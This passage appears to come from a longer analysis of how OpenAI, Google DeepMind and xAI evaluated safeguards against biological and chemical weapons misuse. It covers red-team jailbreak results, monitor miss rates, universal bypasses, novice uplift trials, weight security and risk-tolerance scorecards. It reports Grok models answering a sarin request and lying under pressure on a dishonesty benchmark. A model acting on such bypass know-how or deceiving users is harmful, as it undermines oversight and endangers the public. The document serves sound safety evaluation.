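For both models, OpenAI claimed that its safeguards were robust, meaning that users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". If dangerous help did get through, OpenAI said it would detect the misuse and respond before severe harm resulted. It also claimed that its security controls further reduced the chance of someone stealing a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

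"Cannot" is a much stronger claim than "sufficiently minimize", and OpenAI weakened it at the end of each safeguards section by acknowledging that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release. Someone with such a jailbreak could get the weeks or months of sustained help that OpenAI's threat model describes. The claim and the acknowledgment are compatible only if OpenAI would cut that person off sooner. Much of the argument therefore depends on OpenAI detecting and banning such users and fixing the jailbreaks they find.

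OpenAI gave three main reasons for considering the risk from unknown jailbreaks sufficiently minimised. First, such jailbreaks would be hard to find. Second, OpenAI might ban users who sought dangerous content and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. Third, it expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and fix them, through a bounty for researchers and a team responsible for fixes.

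The evidence on bans is thin. OpenAI sent two days of red teaming traffic through its enforcement system, which flagged every active red teamer, and staff then banned the accounts. This shows that the process can catch people who frequently ask for dangerous information, but a real attacker could ask less often or open new accounts. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Stein-Perlman expected banned users to open new accounts, and called the assumption that users could not keep jailbreaking the system the shakiest in OpenAI's argument. OpenAI wrote that it had measures against people who return under another account. Its own framework suggests testing how many accounts a red teamer can create without detection and measuring how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak, but neither system card reports a result for either.

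The argument about repairs also has a gap, because it covers only jailbreaks that people make public. OpenAI also searched its traffic for jailbreaks, which might reveal private ones, but it did not estimate how many it would miss. It did not publish anything like Anthropic's forecast of how often a working jailbreak would be available.

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), published a year later, provides some evidence of how enforcement worked in practice. It summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into requests from the summer of 2025. Specialists who reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not notify the authorities. OpenAI said that most of the requests concerned poisons and that it refers credible threats to the police. Pearl's account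 suggests that OpenAI was finding and banning such users, in some cases after they had received accurate answers. It does not identify which models gave the answers or which safeguards were running, so it cannot show that the protections on ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 failed.

OpenAI also listed several other risks that remained, with a reason for accepting each.

| Remaining risk | Model | OpenAI's reason for accepting it |
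|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about what to forbid, so some dangerous content may get through | Both | The policy errs towards refusing too much |
| Users may collect dangerous information in small, harmless-looking pieces | Both | Novices gained no significant uplift in a trial |
| Forbidden content may appear briefly while the agent is working | ChatGPT agent | It is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm |
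| Vetted customers will get a less restricted model | Both | OpenAI vets them and sets strict conditions |
| OpenAI may be unable to tell whether a developer or the developer's customer is misusing the API | GPT-5 | Automated and human checks help to separate the two |

Evidence supports some of these reasons. Red teamers testing ChatGPT agent reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious about safe biology, which supports the point about refusing too much. The reason given for vetted customers relied on a programme that OpenAI was still building. OpenAI stated a belief about content that appears briefly but offered no test to support it.

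GPT-5 was the first model treated as "High" that OpenAI sold through its API. This posed a new problem because a developer can use the API to build a product for thousands of people whom OpenAI never deals with directly. OpenAI introduced an optional label that lets developers indicate which requests come from the same person. If OpenAI saw repeated dangerous requests, it would recommend that the developer use the label, and it might withdraw access if the developer refused. Some business customers also have agreements under which OpenAI does not store the model's answers. OpenAI screens those answers as the model produces them, but it would presumably find it harder to detect a pattern of misuse spread over several months.

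### How often each layer failed

Both models have several layers of safeguards against people seeking dangerous information. OpenAI trained the models to refuse all help with weaponisation and to avoid detailed, practical answers on biology that could serve either research or weapons. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a second monitor, a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the answer.

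| Test | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to difficult prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| Safe responses to risky prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 | 0.957 |
| Share of biology content that the fast classifier caught | 0.960 | Not retested |
| Share of dangerous content that the second monitor caught in difficult cases | 0.838 | Not retested |

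OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for its tests. The second monitor's test included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so its miss rate of 16.2 per cent does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. The monitor can also catch unsafe answers that the model gives. If ChatGPT agent gives unsafe answers to 12.1 per cent of difficult prompts and the monitor misses 16.2 per cent of those answers, about 2 per cent of the prompts produce an unsafe answer that gets through. This calculation assumes that the model and the monitor fail independently. OpenAI tested them on different sets of prompts, so the system cards don't show whether they do.

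The figure still helps explain why OpenAI worried most about universal jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker needs 30 forbidden answers and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success. The attacker would need about 1,500 attempts on average, and nearly all of them would give OpenAI a chance to notice the attack. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker might need little more than 30 attempts.

OpenAI published a minimum standard for only one layer, the classifier that detects biology content. It had to catch at least 95 per cent of that content, and it caught 96 per cent. OpenAI's framework asks for a threshold for each safeguard, but the company published none for the trained model or the second monitor. Without a threshold, readers cannot tell whether 0.838 was a pass, a narrow pass or a failure that other layers made up for.

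OpenAI did not retest the monitors for GPT-5 because it was using the same ones. That would be reasonable if GPT-5's answers resembled those of ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer where earlier models would have refused. The monitors may therefore have had to judge more borderline text. A new test would have shown whether this mattered.

### What the red teamers found

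OpenAI also let people it had recruited and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, attack the whole system. Participants in the Gray Swan arena, a platform for red teaming contests, attacked GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested both models with access to non-public information, including the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors.

| Attackers | Model | Effort | Result |
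|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | ChatGPT agent | Not stated | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | ChatGPT agent and earlier systems | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks that worked on early versions |
| 19 red teamers with biology PhDs | GPT-5 through the API | About 380 hours | 46 reports of possible jailbreaks, three with practically useful content |
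| FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | 80 hours | Partial vulnerabilities, and one possible full bypass that badly degraded the answers |
| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every layer |

OpenAI's handling of the 16 submissions on ChatGPT agent depended heavily on unpublished standards. The submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for how dangerous a conversation was. Before release, OpenAI dealt with each one by either changing the system or deciding on review that the content was allowed. It did not publish the thresholds or how many of the 16 it decided to allow.

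OpenAI patched all seven of the universal attacks that UK AISI found on ChatGPT agent. Finding seven in four rounds shows that the early system was weak and that the testing was useful. UK AISI had started with an older model and an earlier set of safeguards, and its special access made the search easier than for an ordinary attacker. Readers most need to know how hard it would be to find an eighth attack on the patched version. OpenAI wrote that it would share the updated system for further testing, so the card doesn't include this information. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Stein-Perlman likewise concluded that OpenAI had shown its safeguards to be moderately robust, but that it was unclear how hard new weaknesses were to find because OpenAI kept fixing the ones testers found.

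OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card before it had finished fixing a known bypass. One of UK AISI's jailbreaks evaded all the safeguards and, OpenAI wrote, "is being patched". OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous flags and eventually been banned. This is plausible for someone who discovers the method by trial and error on one account. Flags and bans offer less protection against someone who learns a finished method from another person, since that user would skip the failed attempts.

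The 46 reports on the API took about 8.2 hours each. Most contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI considered only three specific and practical enough to help someone develop a weapon, or about one for every 127 hours of work. It also said its monitor would have blocked all three. The red teamers had biology PhDs and shared their discoveries, so a lone novice would probably have done worse. But they worked for only ten days, while people attacking OpenAI's models have weeks or months.

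The other GPT-5 results also depend heavily on the monitor. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples from the Gray Swan reports and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were not truly harmful. The system blocked participants every four messages on average. Most of UK AISI's jailbreaks got past the model's own refusals without making its answers worse, but the monitor then flagged the content. The monitor performed well in these tests, but relying on it so heavily means there are fewer independent protections than the list of layers suggests.

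FAR.AI had raised this concern a few weeks earlier. Its testers found that ChatGPT agent relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring was a "potential single point of failure". They also thought that monitoring the reasoning was more robust than checking only the final answer, and that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models they had tested in a comparable way. After its work on GPT-5, FAR.AI pointed to more brittle components. OpenAI wrote that it would outline any unfixed vulnerabilities among the residual risks, but its list of those risks contains only the broad categories described above and none of FAR.AI's specific findings.

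Tests of a later model show why each layer needs its own test. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening, which earlier models had refused. Versions with all the safeguards running refused them throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the weakness. OpenAI fixed the weakness after SecureBio reported it.

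OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with its older model o3. Red teamers judged GPT-5 safer in 60 per cent of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 7 points. In a separate exercise, they tried to get the most complete answers they could about weapons. The two models scored similarly, though o3 often revealed slightly more. OpenAI had released o3 without treating it as "High", and Stein-Perlman pointed out that the company never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift. A small improvement on o3 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was safe enough.

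### The trial with novices

In its most direct test of residual risk, OpenAI examined whether novices could get useful information from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. OpenAI first checked the method with experienced red teamers who had no background in biosafety. It then hired contractors trained in science or engineering fields other than biology. After at least a day to get used to the agent, each participant took two 60-minute quizzes about making anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They could use search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and the agent for the other.

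| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. At 0.6, the average person with the agent would do better than about 73 per cent of people without it. OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values so close to 1 mean that the measured effects were well below 0.6, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the agent had not greatly improved the scores.

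The improvement may still have been too large to accept. A rough calculation from the published margins suggests that the true effect on the abrin quiz could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15, which would raise the average score by about a third. OpenAI chose 0.6 in advance as the effect it wanted to be able to detect, but gave no reason to think a smaller one would be harmless.

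Small gains can compound when a task has many steps. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and a model's help raises the chance of success at each step from 50 to 56 per cent. The chance of completing all ten would roughly triple, from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people try and how much harm each success would do.

An average over 48 people can also hide how well the best of them did, which matters because a biological attack needs one capable person. The published margins imply that abrin scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. Some participants may have done very well with the agent while others wasted their hour on refusals. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI did not publish individual scores and the anthrax quiz showed no similar difference.

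The trial also differed from OpenAI's account of the danger. Participants had an hour, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker would need weeks or months. OpenAI had built its threat model around a respiratory virus, but the trial covered abrin, a toxin that cannot spread, and anthrax, which very rarely passes from person to person. The participants in the main part of the trial were also not experienced jailbreakers. However, the trial may overstate how much a novice could achieve in a laboratory, because doing well on a quiz is much easier than making a working weapon.

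Anthropic's trial was much smaller but included a group with an unguarded model, which OpenAI's did not. OpenAI's results therefore don't show whether the safeguards kept the effect small or the agent would have helped little without them. The small effect would be good evidence that the safeguards worked if the unguarded agent would have raised scores by 30 points, but almost no evidence if it would not have helped much either.

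Despite these limits, OpenAI used the trial to dismiss the risk that users would collect dangerous information piece by piece over several sessions, which a one-hour quiz cannot test. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI relied on the same argument and described no new trial with novices among its safeguard tests, although GPT-5 was a different model and was also available through the API.

### Theft of the weights

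OpenAI discussed stolen weights in a short passage that is almost identical in the two cards. It wrote that it combines limits on access, hardened infrastructure, controls on data leaving its systems, and monitoring, and that it has teams for threat intelligence, incident response and insider risk. It did not say which attackers these measures should stop, claim one of RAND's security levels, or report any test of the measures.

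For "High" models, OpenAI's framework also requires practices such as strong multi-factor authentication, giving staff only the access they need, having several people approve critical changes, and regular outside audits. It describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a single employee to a foreign intelligence agency.

In *ChatGPT Agent*, Stein-Perlman called the card's treatment of security "one vacuous paragraph". It was unclear whether OpenAI was claiming to have met its own "High" security standard, which is so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved the claim. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman had asked OpenAI to state which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, as Anthropic does, and to publish the results of attempted break-ins.

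OpenAI could have named the attackers without revealing how its defences work. Anthropic did so, and Habryka used its list to argue that Anthropic was failing to protect its weights against some of those attackers. OpenAI's critics cannot make the same kind of check because they have no such list.

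## Google DeepMind's and xAI's reports, August 2025

Google DeepMind and xAI published much less than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had released enough test results for critics to dispute what they meant. DeepMind explained how it judged a model's dangers and who might exploit them, but gave no results for its safeguards. xAI gave a numerical limit and several test scores, but did not connect them to any attacker or to a probability of harm.

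### The warning about Deep Think

In its framework, Google DeepMind calls capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Below each level is an alert threshold, which gives the company time to act before a model reaches the level. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, DeepMind reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The company needed more study to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level.

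This judgement relied heavily on 15 experts, eight from the company and seven from outside. They examined what a "low-resourced actor" would need at each stage of an attack, then estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. According to DeepMind, they found that the model helped substantially more than web searches at some stages, but their estimates of an attack's chance of success without the model varied. DeepMind published none of the estimates. Even a wide range would have given readers a starting estimate of the risk without safeguards.

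Outside organisations also tested the model, but had only interim results when DeepMind released it. They found some answers specific enough to act on and others with mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes are more likely to stop a novice than a trained biologist, so it matters whom DeepMind meant by "low-resourced". The card does not specify this attacker's budget, training or time, or estimate how many such people there are. DeepMind withheld its threat models to prevent misuse but, as with Anthropic, that does not justify leaving the attacker's resources undefined.

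### The unpublished safety case

Like Anthropic, DeepMind expected an attacker to need many exchanges with the model, which would give the company chances to notice the attack. DeepMind limited how fast users could send requests and used what it called "model-level and system-level interventions" to prevent dangerous answers. An automated system reviewed past usage, and human reviewers, including weapons specialists, checked what it flagged. DeepMind could then disable the accounts of people misusing the model. Red teams tried to defeat the safeguards with jailbreaks.

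DeepMind's card does not include results for any of these measures, such as the share of dangerous requests the measures blocked, the hours the red teams spent, the number of jailbreaks they found or the limit on requests. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman concluded that DeepMind had given "almost no information about its safeguards". DeepMind had not even specified that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers, although Stein-Perlman believed that it did. The criticism is fair, because the card's closest reference to such classifiers is the phrase "safety filtering", in a list of measures against harmful content of every kind.

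DeepMind justified the release with an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before the launch. Google DeepMind (2025) had announced in February that a safety case must show that severe risks "have been minimised to an acceptable level". The safety case should therefore compare remaining risk with acceptable risk, as outsiders wanted to see, but the model card includes only the safety case's conclusion.

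Seven weeks later, DeepMind added a summary of its "risk acceptance criteria" to version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A model below every critical level is acceptable. A model that reaches a level for misuse is acceptable if, for example, safeguards have brought the risk "to an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". This criterion is circular, because DeepMind judges it partly by whether safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level". DeepMind also considers the scale of the release, the history of similar misuse and the safeguards on competing models. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model with few safeguards, DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Like OpenAI, DeepMind bases how much risk it will accept partly on what its competitors do.

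### A new definition of the danger

In November, DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis, which it did not publish, had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. Under the new criteria, a model below that level is acceptable without a safety case, so DeepMind no longer needed the argument it had kept private in August.

In September, DeepMind had also redefined the level in terms of "additional expected harm at severe scale" instead of a mass casualty event. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises its chance from 1 in 10,000 a year to 2 in 10,000, the additional expected harm is one death a year. The new definition is therefore closer to a risk tolerance, but DeepMind did not publish a figure for "severe scale". It tried to estimate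 the harm in different scenarios and used the estimates to decide which scenarios to prioritise, but it called the estimates highly uncertain and did not publish them.

Gemini 3 Pro beat Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and did about as well on virology, yet it did not reach the new alert threshold. DeepMind said the new framework better reflects real-world harm. That may be true, but DeepMind did not publish either threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the old one was too low or the new one is too high.

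The November report adds a little about safeguards. DeepMind blocks answers that help with an attack "in a concrete way" and allows the kind of information found in textbooks. The report lists query filters and special training among the protections DeepMind may use, but still gives no figures for how well they resist jailbreaks.

### DeepMind's security claim

Google DeepMind gave no evidence for its claim that Deep Think's security met RAND's SL2, the level its framework required for a model with dangerous CBRN abilities. In version 3.0 of the framework, DeepMind explained that it follows RAND's goals for each level, not the specific measures RAND lists. This is a reasonable choice because RAND did not intend the measures as a compliance standard, but it gives outside readers no checklist to compare with DeepMind's practice.

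The more serious problem is that DeepMind chose a security level that Stein-Perlman thought too low to stop criminals from stealing and publishing the weights. DeepMind described who it feared would misuse the model but did not discuss how that person might benefit if a more capable thief stole the weights. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, DeepMind listed types of security controls but did not claim to meet a RAND level.

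### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, breaking with what Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described as an industry standard. On 20 August, xAI (2025) published the card alongside its *Risk Management Framework*. According to the card, Grok 4 without safeguards scored 60 or 71 per cent on a test of practical virology, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22.1 per cent.

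The framework contains two numbers that might look like a risk tolerance. One defines a catastrophe, and xAI uses it to identify the requests that need stronger safeguards. These are requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. "Non-trivial" is xAI's only indication of probability. The definition had already appeared in xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, and it covers much smaller attacks than OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

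The other number is a condition for release. A system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on a biology and chemistry test that xAI developed with SecureBio. This limit applies to the whole system, whereas OpenAI had published a minimum score for one classifier. xAI calls the limit a risk acceptance criterion, but an answer rate measures only how often safeguards fail on a list of questions, which is one part of the risk.

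Suppose the list has 200 restricted questions and two systems each answer nine of them, or 4.5 per cent. Both systems would pass, even if one gave answers on unrelated topics that may be of little use to an attacker and the other gave answers about the one step the attacker cannot manage, which may be enough. A persistent attacker can also get far more from a system than would be expected from its score. If each attempt independently has a 4 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 60 wordings of a question has about a 91 per cent chance of getting an answer.

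In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Stein-Perlman pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the limit applied to requests with jailbreaks. Even if it did, a fixed set of jailbreaks would be a poor test. Stein-Perlman wanted xAI to have people attack the system and to plan how to fix the weaknesses they found.

The answer rate also doesn't depend on how many people want to build a weapon, or on whether they are novices or virologists. To turn its limit on the answer rate into a risk tolerance, xAI would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is when a system just meets that limit, and explain why that likelihood is acceptable.

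The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, objected that xAI had not tied its limits to "any specific threat scenarios" or safeguards. This is slightly too harsh, because xAI described five steps at which it restricts help: planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding what makes a pathogen more harmful, and carrying out laboratory methods. The restricted questions presumably concern these steps, but xAI did not explain how the questions were divided among them or who would be asking.

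xAI's limits were not binding either. For the risk of losing control of a model, it set a maximum dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Grok 4 passed with 43 per cent. The week after publishing the framework, according to Stein-Perlman, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework does allow for cases in which the benefits of a release outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, but a company that can waive a limit in this way has not committed itself to a maximum risk.

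In December, xAI (2025) kept the 1 in 20 limit but adopted California law's definition of catastrophe, which includes the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) omitted the limit and promised to apply acceptance criteria to each risk, but gave no figures for them.

### What Grok 4's scores measured

In the Grok 4 card, xAI reported that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in its main test. The table compares these results with those in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Ranges in the table cover different versions of a model.

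| Test | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 5–7% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered when the user adds a jailbreak | 0–1% | 0–2% | 1–2% |
| Harmful tasks attempted as an agent (AgentHarm) | 14% | 4–14% | 30% |

These results do not show whether Grok 4 met the 1 in 20 limit, and Stein-Perlman noted that xAI never reported whether it did. The limit applies to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but the main test covered many kinds of crime. The Grok 4.1 results also raise doubts about whether the jailbreaks were a good test. Adding a jailbreak made the model less likely to answer, so the jailbreaks may have made harmful requests easier for it to detect. A real attacker would drop such a method and try another.

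The main test was also narrow in the kind of request it used. xAI built it from thousands of requests, in six languages, that showed "clear intent" to commit a crime, but someone who wants to make a weapon has no reason to reveal that intent. About a week after the card appeared, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman suspected that the test contained only requests with an openly harmful purpose. This fits xAI's description and would explain how the model could score 0 per cent on the test and still answer the sarin request.

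Stein-Perlman allowed that xAI might have meant to let such requests through, because its safeguards could be "narrow but effective". Narrow safeguards would be sensible, since blocking all of chemistry would harm many legitimate users and stop few attackers. But that explanation does not fit this case well, because the framework restricts help with producing chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes sarin. xAI exempts information that is easy to find online, so its best defence would be that the answer added nothing to a web search. The model soon began refusing the request, which suggests that xAI did not consider the earlier answer acceptable.

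Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its own customers, found that Grok 4 scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than other models it had evaluated. In the card, xAI cited third-party testing only for the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Stein-Perlman, the first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester, and xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change.

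xAI rated the overall risk as low and wrote that its measures could "curtail a majority of the risk", which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all of it.

### The filters

Because Grok 4 was so capable in biology, xAI added "narrow, topically-focused filters" to all its products. Stein-Perlman complained that xAI had explained neither what it meant by filters nor how well they worked. xAI had partly explained what it meant. It described them in the card as "model-based" filters on inputs, and in the framework as AI-powered filters that look for the five restricted steps and return a short refusal. It remained unclear whether they also checked the model's answers, which matters when a harmless-looking question produces a dangerous reply.

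The second complaint is correct for Grok 4, because xAI published no test of its filters. The company partly filled this gap in the Grok 4.1 card, reporting that the input filter missed fewer than 10 per cent of restricted biology requests. In the Grok 4.20 card, it wrote that the filter refused almost all "direct requests" on restricted subjects. Direct requests are the easiest kind to catch, so this is weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who disguises a request.

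In 2026, xAI reported stronger evidence for a different model, Grok 4.6. LatchBio, a biology software company, had found it better at refusing dangerous biology queries than any other leading system it tested, with no loss of performance on routine work. The tests included queries from red teamers. This comparison could support a claim that Grok 4.6 was safer than its competitors, but it does not show that the remaining risk was low.

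### Security against a "motivated non-state actor"

xAI claimed in its August framework that its security was "sufficient to prevent" theft of critical model information by "a motivated non-state actor". This names an attacker, which OpenAI did not do. Taken literally, it is also a broader claim than Anthropic's. A motivated non-state actor could be a lone hacker, a crime syndicate, a dishonest employee or one of the few private groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic's standard does not cover all of these.

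xAI supported the claim with no list of controls, test results or audit. Stein-Perlman called it "not credible", because few technology companies are that secure and even Google does not claim to be. Two incidents added to the doubt. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. The published conversations are weak evidence, since a company can mishandle chats and still guard its weights well. The alleged theft of code is more relevant because it concerns an insider, though xAI may protect its weights more strictly than its code.

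Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI could let an auditor examine its security and comment publicly, or publish the results of attempted break-ins without the sensitive details. In December 2025, xAI repeated the claim and added that it encrypts its weights, restricts access by role and monitors for unauthorised transfers. These are common practices, and xAI did not report how well they worked.

By June 2026, xAI had dropped the claim. It cited a US government security standard and outside evaluations of its controls. It also promised to maintain a "Security Goal" listing the attackers it plans to withstand, including insiders and state-sponsored groups, but did not say which of these attackers its current security could stop.

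## What the scorecards found about risk tolerance

None of the four companies published a comparison between the risk left after its safeguards and a level of risk it had agreed to accept. A company could still have set that level in its framework, but SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, two non-profits that grade AI companies, looked there and found very little.

In the more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI's researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They published it in December 2025 and changed some of the totals in a March 2026 revision. For Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, they graded the versions that applied to the 2025 safeguard reports, but for Google DeepMind they graded the September 2025 version, which came out after the Deep Think card.

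### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Stelling and colleagues adapted their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first sets its risk tolerance by naming a harm of a given size and the highest probability it will accept. Their example is a less than 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Nobody can measure such a probability directly before a release, so the company also needs measurable proxies, a key risk indicator for how dangerous the model is and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work. The company sets their thresholds in pairs. If a model reaches a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities, its safeguards must be correspondingly strong.

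Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that its model enables an attack killing more than a thousand people. It estimates that without safeguards, a model able to outscore expert virologists would create a 1 in 100 chance. The safeguards must therefore prevent at least nine in ten of these attacks. To leave a margin for error, the developer might require that 98 out of 100 testers imitating the attacker fail to get the help they need. If fewer fail, it does not release the model.

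Without the tolerance, the developer could still set both thresholds, but it would have no reason to require 98 failures rather than 80. By choosing its safeguards, it would also be deciding how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders would find that decision hard to examine. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards.

### Twelve frameworks without a tolerance

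Every company scored below 25 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, and only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored above 10 per cent. The table shows the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave Meta and the four companies whose reports appear above.

| Company | Overall | Setting a tolerance | Describing the unacceptable harm | Attaching a probability to it | Numerical thresholds for misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
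| Meta | 21% | 22% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Small gaps between companies mean little, because the study gives inconsistent figures for some totals, differing by a point or more. The overall scores are also a poor guide to risk tolerance, which makes up less than 9 per cent of them. Anthropic came first overall but scored only 7 per cent on risk tolerance.

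Meta scored highest on risk tolerance almost entirely because it described the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. These descriptions set no limit on how likely those outcomes may be. Under the study's weights, a company that described its unacceptable harms perfectly and did nothing else would score about 27 per cent.

No company stated a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI still scored 10 per cent for probability because it defined severe harm in deaths and dollars, and Meta scored the same for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. The companies also did not explain how they would choose a tolerance. Stelling and colleagues looked for public consultation, advice from regulators, and reasons for accepting more risk than other industries do. Only Google DeepMind received any credit,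 for drawing on research and on information that companies share with each other.

Measurable proxies for risk tolerance were mostly missing too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds on dangerous abilities, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI did somewhat better, partly because it put a number on its threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches that threshold if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. OpenAI had no comparable figure for biology. It scored 75 per cent for describing in words what its safeguards against misuse should achieve, but no company scored above 10 per cent for putting such a requirement in numbers.

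Companies were more exact about theft of the weights. Google DeepMind was one of only two to get any credit for numerical security thresholds, which it earned by matching RAND's security levels to dangerous abilities. The best score was 74 per cent for security measures and 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggested that security teams can borrow from established practice in cybersecurity, while people designing safeguards against misuse have no similar practice to draw on. Anthropic's 2025 reports also describe people who might steal the weights more fully than customers who might misuse the models.

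In the study, nine companies scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled or needing less money to draw out a model's abilities. A company that does not track such changes may keep relying on outdated assumptions about attackers.

Finally, no company showed that meeting its thresholds would keep risk below a tolerance, which was almost inevitable because none had set one. Google DeepMind came closest by giving reasons for the security level it attached to each dangerous ability, but those reasons concern theft and do not establish how much misuse would remain.

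### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' policies with the European code of practice, which requires measurable limits on risk. It found no published framework from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. It also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it chose its thresholds. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and shared its list of worrying CBRN abilities only with selected organisations.

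The institute treated Anthropic's capability thresholds as the most risk the company would accept under its existing safeguards. This reading is generous, because the thresholds determine when Anthropic must add protections, not how much risk may remain afterwards.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. They gave Anthropic a B- for its safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Several companies had published fuller policies by then, but the main criticism had not changed. The institute asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones" and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Meta had partly done this in April, when it set numerical test thresholds for some cyberattacks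 but published none for chemical and biological weapons.

The request for thresholds tied to risk matters because a number alone would not be enough. Anthropic already had a numerical threshold for its biological weapons test, but it published no estimate of how likely a model at that score was to contribute to a catastrophe.

The two assessors' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts decided the grades.

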